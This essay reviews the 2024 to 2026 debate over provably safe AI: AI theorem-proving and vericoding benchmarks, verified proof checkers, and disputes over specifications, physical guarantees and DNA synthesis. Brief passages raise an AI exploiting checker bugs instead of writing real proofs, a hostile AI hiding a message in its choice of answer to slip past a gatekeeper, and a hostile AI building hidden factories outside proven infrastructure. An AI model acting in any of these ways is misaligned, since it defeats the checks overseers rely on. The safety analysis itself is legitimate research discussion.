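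"PhD level" is a vague description, but skeptics of the wider claims for AI accepted it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), written that summer, grants that AI was producing results "at the level of PhD researchers", but argues that it was nowhere near as capable as experienced academics. By October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, were calling AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", both formally and informally. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came a month later. It took months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

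Omohundro was also sometimes premature. In September 2024 he called OpenAI's o1 model a possible "enabling event" for verified software. A few months later he wrote that its successor, o3, appeared to be "super-human in mathematics" and perhaps in theorem proving and verified software too. Models of that generation could prove many short programs correct in Dafny, a language that automates most of the proof, but they rarely did so in Lean, as the benchmarks below show.

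The Llama scenario failed for largely non-mathematical reasons. Someone would have had to write specifications for the world's software and persuade its owners to replace it. Omohundro acknowledged this in the 2024 debate over *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, writing that the necessary changes would probably come only after large AI-powered attacks had begun, and that until then society was unlikely to replace its power-grid controllers or voting machines. His forecasts about provers have been much more accurate than the scenario's forecast of how fast people would use them.

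### Proving programs correct

Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean having an AI write both the code and the proof from a formal specification. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* surveys several of them.

VERINA, a benchmark published in 2025, has 189 programming tasks in Lean. It scores code, specifications and proofs separately. With one try at each, the best model in the original tests wrote correct code for more than half of the tasks and a satisfactory specification for about half, but a valid proof for fewer than one in twenty.

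*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) covers far more ground, with about 12,500 formal specifications in three languages. The AI receives the specification and has to supply the rest. In September 2025 the success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust (with a verification tool called Verus) and 27% in Lean. The three sets contain different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but the languages also demand different amounts of proof. Here is Turing's factorial program from 1949 in Dafny:

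```dafny
function Fact(n: nat): nat {
  if n == 0 then 1 else n * Fact(n - 1)
}

method Factorial(n: nat) returns (u: nat)
  ensures u == Fact(n)
{
  u := 1;
  var r: nat := 0;
  while r < n
    invariant r <= n && u == Fact(r)
  {
    r := r + 1;
    u := r * u;
  }
}
```

The function `Fact` and the line beginning `ensures` are the specification. The line beginning `invariant` is the only part of the proof anyone has to write, and it is the same invariant Turing used. Dafny passes the rest of the proof to an automatic solver.

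Verus also uses a solver, but ordinary Rust integers have a maximum size. A 64-bit integer can hold 20! but not 21!, so the same program in Rust needs a specification that limits n to 20 and a proof that no intermediate result exceeds the maximum. The AI also has to satisfy Rust's strict rules about which part of a program may change which piece of memory.

In Lean, the AI usually has to write out the proof as a series of tactics, though this may be getting easier. A timeline from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists a powerful new automatic tactic in August 2025 and a tool for verifying Dafny-style programs two months later.

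Lean's extra work gives a stronger guarantee. When Dafny accepts a program, the user has to trust Dafny's translator and solver, both large pieces of software. Lean produces a complete proof that a small independent checker can recheck. Tegmark says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof, but a checker that small needs a proof with every step written out, which Dafny doesn't normally produce. Lean's 27% is therefore more relevant than Dafny's 82% for a gatekeeper of the kind Omohundro describes.

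Tegmark also reports that AI's success at an easier task, proving existing code correct, rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The test, DafnyBench, is a set of 782 programs stripped of the hints that Dafny needs, such as invariants, which the AI has to put back. The 68% was the best single model's score in 2024, but the 2025 figure, 96.8%, is the share of programs that at least one of several models solved. The best single model in the 2025 results, Claude Opus, solved 89.2%, so the like-for-like improvement is from 68% to 89%. Combining models is still sensible, because Dafny rejects the failures automatically and the only drawback is the extra computing.

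Adding plain-English task descriptions to the formal specifications did not help. The share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in one Dafny test and from 46.8% to 37.8% in the matching Verus test.

All these scores are more than a year old and come from models such as GPT-5, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The tests have also become more like real work. The 2026 thesis uses Dalek Bench, in which an AI must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository, where each proof depends on definitions and lemmas in other files.

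### Verified software in use

In the same November 2025 talk, Tegmark said his group was verifying the Signal messaging app, which would make it "the first ever formally verified messaging app". He gave no figures for the size or cost of the work and did not say which properties the group intended to prove. A proof that the encryption code computes the right function would be useful, but it would not show that the whole app keeps messages private.

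In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people used them to find several in Lean's kernel, which is its official proof checker, and in other Lean checkers. Such a bug could let a checker accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some users worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, though he has not seen an AI do so without being told to.

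Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker that could not accept a false proof. In July he began building one with Claude's help that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on set theory. It eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but justifying every step made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. His next checker, con-leche, comes with a single proof, relative to set theory, that the program never accepts a false proof, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs. Volunteers used it on the Riemann proof soon after he created it.

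In November 2026, verified software did an important job, and did it on a proof that an AI had largely written. But a proof checker is unusually well suited to formal verification, because it reads a file and outputs yes or no, and mathematicians already agree on which answer is right.

### What a price per theorem leaves out

Omohundro expects AI to produce verified systems "rapidly and cheaply". The best evidence on price comes from AlphaProof Nexus. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. An attempt at a problem that had been open for decades now costs about as much as one line of verified C code in seL4, which cost $362 per line.

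But most attempts fail. If Nexus spent $300 on each of the 353 Erdős problems, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine it solved. That is still cheap by the standards of research mathematics. Cost comparisons can also omit the hardest problems. *h1* (2026), which describes a newer prover, compares it with Nexus on six Erdős problems, but its cost graph covers only five. All of h1's attempts at the sixth hit a time limit in Lean, so it had no cost per success to plot.

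Solving nine of 353 Erdős problems gives mathematicians nine new theorems, but securing a computer system requires nearly all the proofs. Even at the combined DafnyBench rate of 96.8%, 25 of the 782 programs remain unverified, and an attacker may need only one flaw. However, engineers can rewrite a program to make it easier to verify, which nobody can do with an Erdős problem.

Nexus also started from statements that people had already written in Lean. In a large system, much of the work is finding out what to prove. The seL4 team, for example, had to discover invariants that held across the whole kernel.

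Proof length is no longer the main obstacle. Alpöge's proof has about 85 times as many lines as seL4's, and its parts also depend on one another. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, however, software changes every week. The most useful number for Omohundro's case would be the cost of keeping a system as large as seL4 verified through a year of ordinary updates.

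## The dispute over specifications, physical systems and attackers, 2024 to 2026

Omohundro's critics have concentrated on the tasks that would remain even if AI could prove any true theorem about a program for a few dollars. Someone would still have to choose the theorem, make sure the real machine matches the model in the proof, and replace the software already in use. Much of the argument took place on web forums in 2024 and early 2025, and Omohundro took part at length.

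### Harm to other systems

A commenter who admired proof-carrying code wrote below Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a C program can come with a proof that it has no buffer overflows, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But the commenter asked how anyone could prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in some MySQL database server on the internet.

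The two requirements have different forms. Write P(x) for what the program does on input x. The first requirement concerns only the program, while the second also involves every other system S that its output might reach:

$$\forall x,\ \mathrm{Safe}(P(x)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\ \forall S,\ \mathrm{Unharmed}(S, P(x)).$$

Proving the second would take an accurate model of every such system, including bugs that nobody has found yet.

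Omohundro replied that he mainly wants proofs for "much more mundane things". He wants to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, which means proving for each important system S that

$$\forall y,\ \mathrm{Unharmed}(S, y),$$

whatever message y it receives. The people who run the database would verify the database, and nobody would have to analyse all the programs that might contact it. This is a good answer for systems that people have verified. It does nothing for the rest, or for harms that don't involve breaking into anything, such as an AI talking someone into a fraud.

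### Who writes the specifications

Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a library of safety specifications that engineers can search, combine and reuse. They also want automated searches for gaps in the specifications, and research into how to tell whether a specification is complete.

A commenter on their post who had worked on provable security in cryptography was doubtful. The commenter feared that people would accept a design as proven safe and later find a mistake in the proof or the formalization. Cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler than the ones Omohundro needs.

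Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that AI could show people surprising consequences of a draft specification, so that they notice what they left out. In the sorting example, it could point out that a function returning an empty list would pass. But *September 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a newsletter sympathetic to the approach, warns that if language models make it easy to meet a specification, the weak point becomes where the specification came from. In the VERINA tests of 2025, the best model wrote a satisfactory specification for only about half of the tasks.

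A hostile AI could also exploit the choices that a correct specification leaves open. If 1,024 answers are equally acceptable, an AI can hide a 10-bit message in its choice of answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This works for a sorted list of numbers, which has only one correct order, but not for a sorting program, which an AI could write in countless ways. For such cases, Ammann suggests limiting the number of bits instead.

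The objection is weakest for properties like memory safety, which mean the same thing for every program, so experts can define them once for everyone to reuse. It is much stronger for requirements specific to one hospital or power station. A library can supply parts of those specifications, but someone who knows the site has to notice what is missing.

### Proofs about physical machines

In an August 2024 essay, Dickson argues that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used the verification tool PropCheck to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. This did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software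 accounts for about 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

He concludes that guarantees about AI in the physical world will at best concern rough approximations over short periods. Omohundro disagrees about the short periods, because an engineer can often prove a limit on what a system does without simulating it. He gives the example of a weight on an ideal spring, which obeys

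$$m\ddot{x} = -kx.$$

Its total energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \dot{x}\,(m\ddot{x} + kx) = 0.$$

The energy never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting position. For a spring with k = 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the limit is 10 centimetres.

In the same example, an attacker who pushes the weight with a force F changes the energy at the rate Fẋ, and well-timed pushes can make the weight swing as far as the spring allows. The theorem about the ideal spring is still true, but it no longer applies to this spring. To get a useful guarantee, the engineer has to add an assumption about how hard anyone can push.

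Omohundro accepts that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, and for the most important infrastructure he wants that class to include anything that obeys the laws of physics. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that physicists already know all the laws that matter in everyday life. His critics mostly replied that engineers can't derive the behaviour of steel or water from those laws alone. They use approximations backed by experiments, and an attacker can look for conditions in which the approximations fail. One commenter added that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably build one that followed every current design rule. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would probably not withstand powerful AI, and said this was why engineers needed more detailed models.

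Choosing how much detail to include in a model of a physical system is hard. In the same discussion, a commenter asked how anyone could prove that a cargo ship would not lose power and hit a bridge, as one did in Baltimore in 2024. The calculation is impossible in a model built from basic physics, while a proof based on a circuit diagram is easy but worthless because the diagram assumes that power supplies never fail. In reply, Omohundro promised less than he does for software. He said that nobody can prevent all physical failures, but that engineers can prove limits on their probability and design systems to contain the damage.

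An attack called rowhammer shows how a proof can rest on a false assumption about hardware. A program rapidly accesses the memory cells on either side of a protected cell, and electrical interference changes the protected cell even though the program never writes to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, use this example in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A proof that the program cannot change the cell would be correct for ideal transistors but wrong about the chip. Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for a proof that AI is safe, because they think no such proof is possible and that the danger is obvious without one.

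Omohundro had used rowhammer a year earlier to argue for more formal modelling. He wants a model of the chip's electromagnetic behaviour that identifies every dangerous pattern of memory access, and AI that rewrites programs so that they provably never produce one. This might stop rowhammer, but engineers could add the effect to their models only after someone had discovered it, and a proof can't protect against physical effects that nobody has thought to model.

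### From safe DNA to approved DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that provably safe infrastructure would limit AI for biochemical design to designs that were "provably safe for humans" and prevent DNA synthesis machines from running without a proof of safety. Dickson took this to mean proving that a given DNA sequence is harmless, which he argued would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading research group managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

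Zac Hatfield-Dodds read the paper the same way. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test software with randomly generated inputs. In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said the proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replied in early 2025 that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic test of which sequences are safe. They assumed a whitelist of sequences chosen by people, such as a biosafety board. The proof would show only that the machine cannot make any other sequence. He had described a similar scheme in August 2024, in which a governing body would cryptographically sign each approved sequence.

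| Version | What a proof would show | Who or what judges the biology |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | AI makes only designs that are safe for humans | The proof itself |
| Another example in the same paper | The machine cannot make certain pathogens | Whoever lists the pathogens |
| Omohundro, 2025 | The machine makes only approved sequences | A biosafety board |
| Ammann, 2025 | A virus cannot enter human cells | A model of how proteins interact |

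The 2023 paper therefore supports both readings, but Omohundro now defends only the narrower one. That reading is far more credible, because checking a signature requires no knowledge of biology. But it offers less protection, since the machine will make a dangerous sequence if the board approves it. Scientists who work with new sequences will also have to wait for approval.

Ammann still hopes to prove something about the biology. Her test would compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The test is deliberately too strict, so it would also block some helpful gene therapies. She says it is too hard to do at present. It also covers only one route to harm. As Dickson had pointed out, someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

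### Matching the proof to the machine

Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it makes only approved sequences. Dickson asks how the laboratory can know that the proof describes this particular machine, which might have hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. Checking could mean taking the machine apart. A customer using a chatbot that runs on a company's servers cannot inspect the system at all.

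In Ammann's cryptographic answer, the machine uses a stored secret key to confirm its identity, and anyone can check the result. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts add sensors that erase the key if someone tampers with the machine, so it can no longer identify itself.

This would make it much harder to swap or alter a machine after it leaves the factory. But the key shows only that the manufacturer put it there and that no sensor has gone off since, not that the factory built the circuit described in the proof. Ammann agrees that buyers must also be able to trust the hardware. Dickson thought proofs about physical systems would need continuous inspection. Good sensors could replace much of that inspection, though someone would still have to inspect the factory.

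### An expert who declined to sign

Dalrymple and colleagues offered Hatfield-Dodds co-authorship of the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI paper. He supports the research but declined, saying that the paper was too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods, and that none of its proposals would guarantee safety. In his view, safety depends on a whole system, including the people around it.

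His talk makes three arguments. The first is that neural networks are too large to verify, and that their arithmetic is awkward. Computers round the numbers they store, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

$$(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1 = 1.$$

A proof that treats a network's floating-point numbers as real numbers can be wrong about the actual network. Omohundro largely agrees that verifying large networks is impractical, so he now relies on gatekeepers.

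Hatfield-Dodds's second argument is that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model is accurate. Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being precise. A prediction that a machine will stay below 50 degrees may be reliable even if nobody can predict its exact temperature. She would also monitor the machine and hand control to a simpler backup system if its behaviour departed from the model's predictions. In one such design, engineers need only prove that the backup could still recover the situation over the next two steps.

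Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models could be both reliable and informative enough to be useful. He liked the monitoring, but said it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This second criticism goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can detect signs that it is wrong. But safety then also depends on detecting those signs in time, so he is right that the proof alone doesn't ensure safety.

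The third argument concerns "tool AI", which answers questions but does not act. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can turn such a tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the best next action and send the answer to a robot. A gatekeeper on the robot would still block unsafe actions, but the user could buy a robot without one.

Omohundro wrote that the talk had reversed his claim, which is that complex systems without proofs are very likely to be unsafe, not that proofs make safety easy. He and Hatfield-Dodds could both be right, since proofs could be necessary against powerful AI and still not be enough.

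Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates argue for the importance of the approach by citing dangerous AI in general, then defend its feasibility by limiting it to simple, well-understood settings. Ammann's account of its scope supports this complaint. She thinks it suits power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. She also excludes AI that can discover and exploit new physics. Omohundro is more ambitious than Ammann, and wants protection against anything that obeys the laws of physics.

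### The bet on an unpickable lock

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested projects that included a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Hatfield-Dodds called it a great proposal and offered to bet that nobody would try it, or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that such projects should happen, not predicting that they would. He added that he saw no huge barriers.

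A co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper accepted the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. By the end of 2026, someone must have proved that nobody can mechanically pick a particular lock design, and built at least three matching copies. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys, and lockpickers must be able to study it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it.

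The lock is a good test because it raises problems of both specification and physics. One commenter asked whether picking would include using an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own shape. Omohundro suggested a design that might defeat even such a key. In ordinary locks, the parts that touch the key also check whether it is correct, so a lockpicker can feel when a pin is in the right place. His design would separate the two functions, so that the parts a lockpicker can reach contain no information about the correct key.

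At these odds, the person betting on the lock needs a better than 1 in 11 chance of winning, about 9%, to expect a profit. He later put his chance below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. Hatfield-Dodds wins on 31 December 2026 unless a qualifying lock exists by then. If he wins because nobody tried to build one, the result will be better evidence of how much interest the idea attracted than of whether such a lock is possible.

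### Replacing old software before attackers break it

Omohundro answered the halting problem by saying that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Most existing software was not designed that way. He expects the transition to be very difficult, and wrote that it "may involve great hardship and loss of life".

One commenter estimated that replacing the world's infrastructure would take at least five to ten years of work on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but worried more about changing people's habits, such as getting programmers to use formal verification, and replacing physical equipment. Omohundro answered that programmers would not have to learn formal verification, only realise that it matters and have AI do it. Someone would still have to persuade them that it matters and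 replace the equipment.

Ammann mentions research on inferring specifications from old code and its tests, which would save a lot of labour. But old code is an unreliable guide to what its owners want. If a login system has accepted expired passwords for ten years, a specification inferred from the code may allow them too. The AI could then write a replacement with the same flaw and prove it correct.

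AI that can reason formally about programs also helps attackers. When it tries to prove that a program is secure, it may instead find an input that breaks the program, which an attacker can build on. Old software probably contains such flaws, so attackers can benefit immediately, while defenders have to repair or replace the program. Once a program has a valid proof of security, an attacker has to look for an error in the proof's specification or assumptions. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more therefore depends largely on how quickly people replace old software.

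In September 2024, in the week OpenAI released o1, Omohundro wrote that the abilities he had been waiting for would also make cyberattacks more powerful, so infrastructure might need protection sooner than many people had expected. He suggested rapidly introducing "coarse protective measures" and building better systems later. Ammann is more hopeful about the long run. She argues that ordinary AI bug-finders help attackers as much as defenders, whereas verified software could end the contest between them.

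This happened on a small scale with Lean's own proof checkers in 2026. People first used AI to find bugs in them, as Omohundro had feared, and Breitner's verified checker followed within months. But Breitner was replacing one small program that had an unusually clear specification and expert users who wanted a better checker.

Even a complete replacement would protect only the systems people had rebuilt. One commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own factories underground or in space, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge". His plans for a safe world require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought networks of sensors might help find any AI that did not. He said he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.
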